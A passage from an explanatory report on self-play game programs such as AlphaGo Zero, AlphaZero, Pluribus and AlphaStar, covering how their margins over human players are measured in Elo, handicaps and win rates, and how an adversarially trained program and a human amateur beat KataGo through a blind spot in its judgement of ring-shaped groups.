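# How far self-play systems go beyond human performance, and what it costs to get there

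## Self-play, playing strength and what counts as human level

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against itself. The program takes both sides, records who won, and adjusts its settings to play a little better in later games. Researchers have used the method since the 1950s, but most people heard of it through Go, the East Asian board game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the top professional Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) treats the match as a turning point for the field. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games and partly from its own. DeepMind's next programs used no human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from the rules alone, and AlphaZero, a more general version from the same year, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

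These programs play better than any human. Measuring how much better requires a scale of playing strength and a fixed human reference point on that scale, and both are less simple than they look from a match score.

### Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon

Arthur Samuel of IBM built an early self-playing program for checkers. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted terms, such as the balance of pieces and the freedom to move. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes how the program learned the weights by acting as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha revised its weights after every move by comparing its earlier score for a position with the score that look-ahead gave a move later, while Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. After Alpha had lost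 a few times, usually three, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically in case it was stuck. After 28 games the program played almost as well as "a better-than-average player", and 8 to 10 hours of machine time were enough for it to outplay its author.

Samuel still supplied much of the program's knowledge. He provided the 38 candidate terms and fixed by hand the rule that more pieces are better than fewer. If he had reversed that rule, the program would have become better at give-away checkers instead.

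Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, needed less help. It started as a neural network with random weights (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). After each move, the training rule adjusted the weights to bring the network's forecast for the previous position closer to its forecast for the new one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the new forecast. At first both sides moved at random, and games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw board position had reached a strong intermediate level, equal to an earlier program that Tesauro had trained on expert games. Version 2.1, which also used hand-made features and a short look-ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point.

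Tesauro also warned that self-play might run into trouble in games without dice. Dice push backgammon into varied positions. Without that variety, a program that plays itself may visit only a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen this in checkers and Go.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero dealt with the problem by putting a tree search inside the training loop and adding randomness. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure, which starts from a single neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability p(a) for every possible move a and a number v that forecasts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win). Before training, the parameters are random,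 so both outputs are noise.

Tree search then improves on the network's probabilities. From the current position the program runs 800 simulations. Each one walks down a tree of moves and replies until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated, runs the network there, and carries the forecast v back up the path, so that every move on the path gets an updated average. At each fork the simulation follows the move with the highest value of

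average value of a + C × p(a) × √n / (1 + n(a))

where n counts the earlier visits to the position, n(a) counts the visits that went on to move a, and C sets how widely the search explores. (Plaat gives the rule in this form for AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero kept the same search.) The right-hand term is large for a move with a high probability that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as visits pile up. A move that looked good at first but leads to poor positions soon loses its share of the simulations.

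After the 800 simulations, the program counts how often the search tried each move. Each move's share of the total becomes its new probability, π(a), and the program draws the moves for both sides from these probabilities. To keep the games varied, it also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position. In TD-Gammon, the dice provided this variety.

The game ends and the rules supply the result, z. Every position from the game now comes with two targets: the search's probabilities π and the result z. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to make this sum small:

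(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared term grows with the forecast's error. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's, and the last term keeps the parameters from growing large. Suppose the network gives a good sacrifice a probability of 5 per cent, but the search, after examining the replies, gives it 60 per cent of its visits. Training then moves the network's probability towards 60 per cent. When a similar position comes up again, the search starts from a better guess and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

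The adjusted network then plays the next games, and the cycle repeats. AlphaGo Zero worked in rounds of 25,000 games, with 1,600 simulations a move, and a new network replaced the old one only if it won more than 55 per cent of the games between them. AlphaZero dropped that test and always played with the latest parameters. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, describes the search as "policy improvement" (a policy is a rule for choosing moves) and the finished games as "policy evaluation".

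### Why the data has no human ceiling, and what it requires

A program that learns by imitating experts copies their errors along with their skill. For about 30 years, nearly all backgammon experts answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", a move that leaves a piece exposed, and a network trained on expert games from the 1980s would have learned to do the same. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move. A few top players tried it in tournaments, and by Tesauro's account slotting had virtually disappeared from tournament play by 1995.

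In self-play, the training targets come from the program's own search and keep changing. Jones (2021) explains in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* that the network plays better with search than without it, so it can always learn from the games it plays with search, whatever its current level. This argument does not involve human skill, which is what Silver and Hassabis (2017) mean in *AlphaGo Zero* when they write that the method is "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Plaat adds that the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so the examples progress from easy to hard, and argues that this is why AlphaGo Zero trained in days while AlphaGo needed weeks or months. That is plausible, but the support Plaat cites is for ordered examples in machine learning generally.

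Self-play can exceed human performance, but it still has limits. Each network that Jones trained on the board game Hex improved for a while and then levelled off, and none can do better than perfect play. The training loop also needs tuning to run well. Plaat reports that groups trying to reproduce AlphaGo Zero have spent much of their time on this.

The main requirements the method places on a task, which Samuel had already listed in 1959, are a definite goal and rules that are definite and known. Samuel remarked that many economically important problems fail the second requirement. AlphaZero depended heavily on both. It had perfect knowledge of the rules, and its search used them to work out the position after each move it considered, to tell when a game was over and to score it. If the rules were inexact, the search would explore the wrong game, and AlphaZero would have no z to learn from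 if games lacked a clear result.

Simulating a game also has to take little time and compute. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, spending about 40 milliseconds on each move. Two people playing nonstop at an hour a game would need about 5,000 years to play that many. Tesauro contrasted simulated board games, which provide potentially unlimited experience, with financial trading, where a learner may have only a fixed set of past prices.

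### The Elo scale

Most claims about the strength of these programs come in Elo points, after Arpad Elo, the physicist and chess master who devised the system. Every player has a number, and the difference d between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. For a rating lead of 200, 10^(−200/400) is 0.316, and 1/(1 + 0.316) is 0.76, so the stronger player should score 76 points in 100 games.

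| Rating lead | Expected score | Ratio of the two players' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 |

After a game, a player who did better than the formula predicted gains points and the opponent loses them, in proportion to the surprise. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with e in place of 10. Read literally, that would make a 200-point lead worth only 62 per cent, but *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* equates 200 points with 75 per cent, which fits the version above.)

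Large Elo gaps are hard to measure directly. At a gap of 800 points, the weaker side scores on average about one point in a hundred games, and a match that ends 100–0 gives only a lower bound on the difference. Draws also narrow rating gaps, and Silver and colleagues note that their frequency in top-level chess compresses its ratings compared with those of shogi or Go. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a champion chess program, but its 28 wins and 72 draws gave it 64 points, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo.

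Elo ratings are also relative to a pool of players, and adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would not change any predictions. In April 2018 the chess player Tatev Abrahamyan was rated 2,366 by FIDE, the world chess federation, and 2,473 by the US federation, though her skill was presumably the same. Ratings from different games can't be compared, so the difference between AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 in Go and Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2,882 in chess is meaningless. Chess and Go have no perfect player to use as a fixed reference point, but in Hex a program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones therefore set MoHex's rating to zero and measured other players down from there.

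The other limit is that a single number per player implies that if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A tends to beat C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors and, in part, in the video game StarCraft II. Suppose A beats B in 75 per cent of games, B beats C in 75 per cent, and C beats A in 75 per cent. If the organisers schedule only A against B and B against C, A ends up 382 points above C, and the formula predicts a 90 per cent score for A against C, although C actually wins 75 per cent of their games. If they schedule only B against C and C against A, A finishes last. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) proved in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that whenever the true chances do not fit one additive scale, at least two schedules lead to different final ratings.

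An additive scale requires more than a consistent ranking, because the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can misrank players even when the order of who beats whom is consistent. Suppose A beats both B and C 55 per cent of the time, and B beats C 95 per cent of the time. If all three meet equally often, B collects the most points and Elo ranks B above A.

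Bertrand and colleagues describe chess, shogi and Go as mostly transitive, so rankings in these games are probably reliable, but the sizes of the rating gaps are less so. Silver and colleagues computed AlphaZero's training curves from games played at one second a move between successive versions of AlphaZero and one outside program, whose rating they took from published values. That rating is the curves' only link to human play, and everything above it depends on the assumption that rating gaps add up.

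### What "human level" can mean

Samuel's checkers program shows how loosely people use the phrase "human level". In 1962 it won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM presented as one of the foremost players in the United States. Popular writers exaggerated the win and eventually called checkers a solved game. Jonathan Schaeffer, in an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, points out that Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut championship and lost the game through a bad blunder. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world title and lost all eight.

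"Human level" can refer to at least five different standards. The lowest is a beginner who has just learned the rules. Tesauro found that the simple rules of thumb a network learns in its first few thousand games of backgammon are enough to beat typical beginners. In chess, the median player is far weaker if one counts everyone who knows how the pieces move than if one counts only people who enter tournaments. Professionals are much stronger than either median player, but still well below the top. On FIDE's July 2015 list, 542 players, most of them grandmasters, were rated between 2,500 and 2,599, while Carlsen led with 2,853. By the Elo formula, a grandmaster rated 2,550 would be expected to score about 15 points in 100 games against Carlsen.

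The usual benchmark is the world champion, but champions play against a clock and get tired. Robertie judged TD-Gammon 2.1 to be a few hundredths of a point per game weaker than the best humans, but thought it would be the favourite in a long tournament because it never got tired or careless. Whether it was slightly below or slightly above the champion therefore depends on whether fatigue counts. A stricter standard is the champion with unlimited time to analyse each move. Nobody has a rating for that player, so a program's margin over humans under match conditions is weak evidence that it meets this standard.

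Perfect play is stronger than all of these. It means choosing, in every position, a move that secures the best result obtainable against any reply. In principle, we can find such moves by working backwards from finished games. Programmers have done this for chess positions with six pieces or fewer, and for some with seven, producing tables that give the optimal move. Nobody can do it for the full game, although players have long believed that perfect chess ends in a draw. If so, a perfect player's lead over a very good one is limited, because the very good one can often hold the draw. The gap between random and perfect play is a property of the game. In Hex, Jones found that it widens by about 500 Elo with each step up in board size. The human range, from a beginner to the best player alive, covers part of that gap, and the size of that part differs from game to game.

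Four quantities describe how far a self-play system has gone beyond humans and what it took to get there. The margin over humans is the distance from the best human players to the system, measured in Elo points or match results. Crossing time is how long it took to get from the bottom of the human range to the top, either within one training run or over the decades in which people have been writing programs for the game; the two can differ by a factor of thousands. The third quantity is the resources needed to reach the champion's level, which include training compute (the arithmetic operations used in training, including those that generate the self-play games), the number of games and the money. It excludes test-time compute, which the finished system uses to choose each move. The fourth is the resources needed for each further gain after the system passes the champion, which shows whether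 going beyond humans gets harder. Jones's Hex programs gained roughly 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training compute, until they reached perfect play.

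## How far self-play systems have gone beyond the best human players

### Go: four versions of AlphaGo

DeepMind built four main versions of AlphaGo. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol five months later. AlphaGo Master started from human games and then trained by self-play, while AlphaGo Zero used self-play alone. DeepMind's researchers ran a tournament between the four at five seconds a move, and *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* gives the resulting ratings.

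| Program | Elo rating | Match results |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training | 5,185 | Beat Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, lost 0–100 to a three-day version of Zero |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without tree search | 3,055 | |

The best human player at the time was Ke Jie of China, whose rating was about 3,700 according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Master won the first two games of a best-of-three match against him in May 2017, as Fortune's *Google’s AlphaGo Just Beat the Top Chinese Go Master Again* (2017) reported. It also won the third game.

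AlphaGo Zero's lead over Ke Jie is about 1,485 Elo points. By the Elo formula, Ke Jie should win roughly one game in 5,200 (10^(1485/400) ≈ 5,200). Nobody has tested this prediction, and there are good reasons to doubt it.

The highest ratings come from games played nearly all between programs, most of them versions of AlphaGo. DeepMind's researchers tied the scale to human play using the published ratings of a few older programs and AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. They included the human matches because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". A new version that trains against closely related versions can learn to steer games into positions that they misjudge. If it then beats the old version in 90 per cent of games, it gains 382 points, but a professional who understands those positions would not lose to it as often. Related programs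 may also share a blind spot that their games against each other will not reveal. Researchers later exposed such a blind spot in a strong Go program by training another program to attack it, and an amateur player learned the attack from that program's games and won with it.

A more cautious estimate starts from the 60 online games. If the professionals had had a 5 per cent chance of winning each game, Master would have had a less than 5 per cent chance of winning all 60. Their chances were therefore probably lower, which puts Master at least 500 points above them, although the games were fast, which favours a program. Zero's 89–11 win over Master adds another 363 points. The total is at least about 860 points, and only the second step relies on games between programs. The published gap may be right, but the games against humans cannot confirm it.

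The lead also depends on tree search. Without search, playing only the move with the highest probability, Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, about 650 points below Ke Jie and slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Five seconds of search per move added more than 2,100 points.

Handicap stones provide a second measure. In Go, a weaker player may place extra stones on the board before the game begins, and adjusting the number until the games are close avoids the trouble with lopsided scores. DeepMind put Master three stones ahead of AlphaGo Lee. The two are 1,119 Elo points apart, so a stone was worth about 370 points at that level. At the same rate, Zero's lead over Ke Jie is four stones. A participant in the Go forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* estimated three. Both figures are weak evidence, because DeepMind's comparison was again between programs and the forum estimate was informal.

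A gap of three or four stones seems much smaller than one win in 5,200 games. Amateur ranks in Go are about one stone apart and run from roughly 30 kyu, for a beginner, to 1 kyu and then from 1 dan to 7 dan, a span of about 36 stones. On this measure, AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human by about a tenth of that range. Strong players seldom waste an advantage, so even a small head start decides most of their games, which is partly why the Elo gap is so large.

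### AlphaZero against Stockfish

In chess, the argument has mostly been about how AlphaZero compares with another program, Stockfish. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in their first match, but the way DeepMind had set Stockfish up was widely criticized. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical models of chess skill, reviews the complaints in *Truth From Zero?* (2017). Stockfish had one minute for every move, whether the move was obvious or critical. It played without its usual library of opening moves and tables of perfect endgame play. Its 64 parallel threads had only one gigabyte of memory for sharing their results, which is said to make deep searches less accurate.

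DeepMind addressed most of these criticisms with a longer match in early 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes 1,000 games with three hours for each side plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the best-known tournament for chess programs. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, for a score of 57.5 per cent. This is a lead of about 52 Elo points, compared with 100 in the first match. The critics were right that the first match had overstated AlphaZero's lead, but Stockfish still lost under the better conditions.

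AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a variant with a strong opening library. The library did help Stockfish, which won a substantial number of games with the white pieces, according to the Chess.com report *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. These wins may be partly because DeepMind had added some randomness to AlphaZero's opening moves to avoid repeated games, which Silver and colleagues say caused it to lose more often.

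The complaint that AlphaZero had better hardware is harder to settle. It ran on four of Google's specialised AI chips, and the Chess Programming Wiki mentions a possible hardware advantage. AlphaZero and Stockfish need different kinds of hardware, so their conditions can't be made exactly equal. But AlphaZero still won when it had only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, so a moderate hardware advantage can't explain the result.

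### Today's chess engines against the human record

The highest chess rating any human has reached is 2,882, set by Magnus Carlsen in May 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) adds that the human record is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players study with them. Carlsen was still the world number one in November 2026, but his live rating was at a 15-year low, according to Lichess' *Total Chess Pilot 2026* (2026). Self-play systems are therefore somewhat further ahead of the best current player than of the human record.

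Engine ratings depend heavily on who publishes them. The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists three ratings for Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, ranging from 3,553 to 3,665. CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines, rates the same program much higher in two chess variants that shuffle the starting position, at 3,829 in one and 4,093 in the other, Fischer random chess (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*). These differences come from the pools of opponents and the starting positions.

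For ordinary chess, the lead over the human record of 2,882 is thus about 670 to 780 rating points. A player with the record rating would be expected to score one or two points in 100 games against such an engine, for example by drawing two to four and losing the rest. The engines' ratings come from games against other engines, so the comparison with humans is again the least reliable part. The Swedish Chess Computer Association calibrated its list with games against humans, but that was in 2000. The best engine on that list was rated 3,558 in July 2020. AI Impacts compares this rating with the human record, and the difference of 676 points is consistent with the newer figures.

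In chess, the closest equivalent to handicap stones is time odds. The Stockfish team estimated in 2020 that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core computer, would be level with the human champion if the champion had 1,000 times as long to think. If the human had two hours, the program would have about seven seconds for the whole game. The estimate did not come from a match. Stockfish has since gained several hundred points on the Computer Chess Index, so the handicap would presumably need to be larger today.

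DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers rebuilt its method as Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). This self-play engine is about level with the best of the others in Banks's Fischer random list. Its rating there is 4,080, with a margin of error of 21 points, while the leader, Reckless, has 4,101 and Stockfish 18 has 4,093. Lc0 has done worse in the TCEC, where Stockfish beat it in each of the last six finals, as engine testers note in *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026). The testers disagree about whether the hardware was fair, since Stockfish could use 512 processor threads and Lc0 had eight graphics cards.

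For years, people wrote and tuned Stockfish's search and its evaluation of positions by hand, and this was still true of version 11. Its developers rated it 150 points above the version that lost to AlphaZero, which is more than AlphaZero's lead in either match. If those points carry over to games against AlphaZero, which nobody has checked, hand-built chess programs had caught up with AlphaZero by early 2020.

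Since then the two approaches have merged. Stockfish 12 added a small neural network and gained 90 to 168 points over version 11 on the Computer Chess Index. For version 18, Stockfish's developers could train networks on more than 100 billion positions with evaluations from Lc0. Version 19, released in September 2026, was up to 44 points stronger, and the team used a strong Lc0 network to rescore all of its training positions. The strongest engine in standard chess therefore combines a search written by people with evaluations that come from self-play, so its lead over humans is not due to self-play alone.

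### Draws and the ceiling in chess

AlphaGo Zero's lead in Go is about twice the engines' lead in chess, but this does not mean that computers have improved on human Go twice as much. Go as the programs play it has no draws. In chess, a weaker player can often hold the draw. If the weaker side draws a share D of the games and loses all the rest, the stronger side's lead is

400 × log₁₀((2 − D) / D)

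With D at 72 per cent, as in AlphaZero's first match, this gives 100 points, and with D at 20 per cent it gives 382. In the 1,000-game match, AlphaZero's lead was 52 points with draws included, but it won 155 of the 161 decisive games, which corresponds to a lead of about 565 points if draws are excluded. Ed Schröder, a chess programmer, excluded draws from a whole rating list in *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* and got 4,098 for Stockfish 13, nearly 700 points above the average of its opponents. The ordinary rating predicts match scores and the rating without draws shows which side was outplaying the other, so neither is the single correct one.

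Draws may also put a ceiling on chess ratings. In 2017 Regan estimated that perfect play would have a rating of only about 3,500 to 3,600. He argued that a champion program of that time, with a little randomness in its moves to prevent a prepared refutation, would score at least 10 to 15 per cent against any strategy. The best program was then rated about 3,226 on the TCEC's scale, and an opponent that held it to 10 per cent would be rated 382 points higher, which gives a limit of about 3,600. One reader, Peter Gerdes, objected that a perfect player could choose among equally sound moves the ones most likely to make an opponent go wrong.

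Stockfish 18's ratings of up to 3,665 are on a different scale, so they don't show that it has broken this limit. A program that scored more than 90 per cent against a randomised Stockfish 8 would refute Regan's claim. On the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish 18 leads Stockfish 8 by 348, 356 or 521 points, depending on the column. The first two leads correspond to an expected score of about 88 per cent, and the third to 95 per cent. These figures don't settle the question, but they suggest that Stockfish 18 is either close to Regan's limit or slightly above it.

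Shogi has few draws, and AlphaZero's results there look more like those in Go. It won 91.2 per cent of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion, which is a lead of roughly 400 rating points. Elmo was about as strong as the human champions or stronger. Regan compares AlphaZero's rating of nearly 4,500 with 2,703 for the top human, but the human rating comes from a separate list, and the difference of almost 1,800 points means little without games that connect the two lists.

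### Luck and hidden information in poker and Stratego

Poker players measure strength by the money they win per hand. Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, learned six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, by playing against copies of itself. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports 10,000 hands that Pluribus played against five professionals. It won an average of 0.048 big blinds per hand, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. With a $100 big blind, that is $4.80 per hand.

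Professionals would regard that as a strong win rate, but it takes many hands to distinguish it from luck. Over 10,000 hands, the standard error of the win rate was 25 thousandths of a big blind, even after a statistical correction that removes part of the luck of the cards. This implies that the result of a single hand typically varies by about 2.5 big blinds, some 50 times the average profit. If 100 hands counted as one game, Pluribus would finish ahead in about 58 per cent of games, a lead of about 50 Elo. If 10,000 hands counted as one game, it would finish ahead in about 97 per cent, a lead of around 600 Elo. An Elo figure for poker therefore depends mostly on how many hands count as a game, even when the player's skill is the same.

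Hidden cards limit the margin in another way. A player who can't see the other hands has to bet on probabilities, and the best decision often loses. Good players also have to bluff and vary their play, or opponents will infer their cards from their bets. Pluribus is designed to play a balanced strategy that is hard to exploit. It makes most of its profit from opponents' mistakes and doesn't adapt to particular opponents to win more. A program that did might beat the same professionals by a larger margin, but it would also be easier to exploit.

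In the board game Stratego, each player commands 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent can't see. Even an excellent player must sometimes attack an unidentified piece, so some losses are unavoidable. *Mastering the game of Stratego with model-free multiagent reinforcement learning* (Perolat and colleagues, 2022) reports that DeepMind's program DeepNash won 84 per cent of 50 ranked games against expert humans on the Gravon website. That corresponds to a lead of about 290 Elo points over those opponents, who were strong but not all of championship level. A later program, Ataraxos, decisively beat one of the best human players.

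### Checkers, where perfect play is a draw

No program could beat the best human checkers players by a large margin, because they already play close to perfectly. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta proved in *Checkers Is Solved* (2007) that the game ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. In 1992, the group's program Chinook, which relied more on search and endgame tables than on self-play, lost a match to the world champion Marion Tinsley, who won four games, lost two and drew 33.

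A perfect player in Chinook's place that won the same two games and drew the other 37 would have scored 52.6 per cent, a lead of 18 Elo points. It might have won a few more games by setting better traps, but Tinsley made so few mistakes that there was little to gain. A small margin in checkers therefore does not mean that a program is weak. The same is true of any game that people already play almost perfectly, and Elo cannot distinguish a very good method from an adequate one in such games.

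### StarCraft II and Dota 2

The results in video games are less clear, mainly because of the conditions in which the systems played. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, first imitated human games and then trained against a large group of its own variants. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) reports that AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players. The league holds the top 200 players in each region. This is an excellent result, but it does not show that AlphaStar was better than the best human player, and the evidence for such a margin is weaker than for any other system covered here.

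StarCraft II also rewards speed, so a program's margin over humans depends on how fast it is allowed to act. An earlier version of AlphaStar, which could see all the visible parts of the map at once, beat the professional Grzegorz Komincz 5–0 in December 2018. In January 2019, a version that had to move its view around the map, as humans do, lost to him in a live game. For the Grandmaster test, DeepMind kept the limited view and also capped the number of actions the program could take every five seconds. Without such rules, a program with a mediocre strategy might win through precise clicking, and readers could not tell from the score whether speed or strategy was responsible.

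OpenAI Five learned to play Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, by self-play. It lost to professional teams in August 2018, then beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0 in April 2019. Two games are very little evidence of a margin, since an equally strong team would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. OpenAI then opened the system to the public for several days, and *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that it won 99.4 per cent of more than 7,000 games. That win rate corresponds to an Elo gap of nearly 900 points, but over the people who signed up, not over the champions. All of these 2019 games used a restricted version with 17 of the 117 playable characters. OG had spent years learning the full game, and much of that knowledge was of no use in the match.

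| Game | System and measure | Margin over humans | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, Elo | About 1,485 over Ke Jie on the published scale; at least 860 on a cautious estimate | Few games against humans; ratings rest on related programs |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, handicap | Roughly 3 to 4 stones | No handicap games against Ke Jie behind the estimates |
| Shogi | AlphaZero, Elo | Large, but without a reliable figure | Human and program ratings come from separate lists |
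| Chess | Stockfish 18, Elo | About 670 to 780 over the human record | Draws; perfect play may be close |
| Poker, six players | Pluribus, winnings per hand | 0.048 big blinds over professionals | Luck and hidden cards |
| Stratego | DeepNash, share of games won | 84% against experts | Hidden pieces; mixed field of opponents |
| Checkers | Hypothetical perfect player, Elo | About 18 over Tinsley | Perfect play is a draw, and Tinsley rarely erred |
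| StarCraft II | AlphaStar, rank among players | None shown over the best; above 99.8% of players | Limits on speed and view |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, match score | 2–0 against the world champions | Two games; 17 of 117 characters |

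## Where superhuman players still lose

The margins in Go, chess and shogi come from games against strong opponents who were trying to play well. A program can win nearly all such games and still lose almost every time to an opponent who knows about a particular weakness. Its average-case strength is its expected score against typical strong opponents, and its worst-case strength is its expected score against the opponent best suited to beat it. Game theorists measure worst-case strength by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible counter-strategy gains against a player than it would against perfect play. In rock-paper-scissors, always picking rock does well against people who favour scissors but is as exploitable as a strategy can be, while picking at random has an exploitability of zero.

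Self-play removes a weakness only if the program's copies exploit it during training. They find easy exploits by chance, and training then removes the weaknesses behind them. But Tesauro warned that a program that plays itself may rarely reach some kinds of position. If it misjudges those positions, so does its opponent, which then has no reason to aim for them.

There were still reasons to hope that self-play would be enough. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit. In one form, each side repeatedly finds a best reply to the average of all the other's past strategies. AlphaZero trains only against its latest version, so the proof doesn't cover it. Other researchers had argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises, which would make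 a weak player unlikely to beat a strong one with a trick.

### A program trained to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained a network to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. They froze KataGo's network so that it could no longer learn. The attacking network was much smaller and started from random weights. It played its training games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

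The attacker's tree search predicted the opponent's replies by querying KataGo's network, where AlphaZero would use its own. It therefore looked for moves that work against KataGo, whether or not they would work against anyone else. This requires a copy of KataGo that can evaluate any position, but not access to its weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a superhuman network, so it first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo. It moved on to stronger versions as it began to win, and then played against KataGo with more and more search.

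The first attacker found a loophole. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass at a moment when ending the game gave the attacker more points under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 per cent of its games after using 0.13 per cent of KataGo's training compute, but it could not beat a KataGo that ran even 32 simulations a move. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule against early passing and trained a new attacker. These are its results against the ordinary KataGo, without that rule:

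| KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The attacker used 600 simulations a move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human with 128, and that 10 million would take over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo, or 10 per cent by a later, higher estimate of KataGo's total. An earlier version, trained with about half as much compute, won 94 per cent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

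The attacker won by capturing one very large group. In Go, a player captures connected stones by occupying every empty point next to them. The attacker first placed a small group that looked dead and let KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring. It then slowly surrounded the ring from outside and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at over 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. In a game that the researchers analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found.

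David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone without detecting when that information has gone all the way round a ring. It would then count the same empty points several times and rate the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found positions in which changing the colour of one stone broke the ring and greatly changed KataGo's evaluation, although it barely affected the real state of the game. This shows that the ring shape triggers the error, but it doesn't confirm Wu's explanation.

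More search helps, but not enough to prevent every loss. The researchers took five games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it a billion simulations. It chose a losing move in all five.

The attacker was also bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and the online server KGS ranked it at about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games, about 23 ranks below the strongest amateurs. Its 97.3 per cent score against KataGo would correspond to a lead of over 620 Elo points, so no single rating can describe its results against both KataGo and beginners.

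### The human who used the same plan

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and co-author of the paper, studied the attacker's games and then used the same strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on KGS. He also won after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. By rough estimates, AlphaGo Zero was three or four stones stronger than the best human, and a professional given nine stones should practically never lose to anyone.

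Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another self-play program, while it was running 100,000 simulations a move. The trained attacker did much worse against programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. An experienced Go player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* thinks that the attacker had memorised particular sequences for luring KataGo into a ring, and that the other programs misjudge the final positions just as badly. Pelrine's results fit this explanation, since he could adjust the set-up to each opponent. Wu, writing as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, recalled testing several programs in about 2020 or 2021 and finding the same misjudgement in all of them. Rings are rare in normal games, though, and nobody had realised that an opponent could produce them at will.

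### Three attempts at a defence

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. By May 2023 this had worked against the original attacker, which won none of 400 games against a new network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations.

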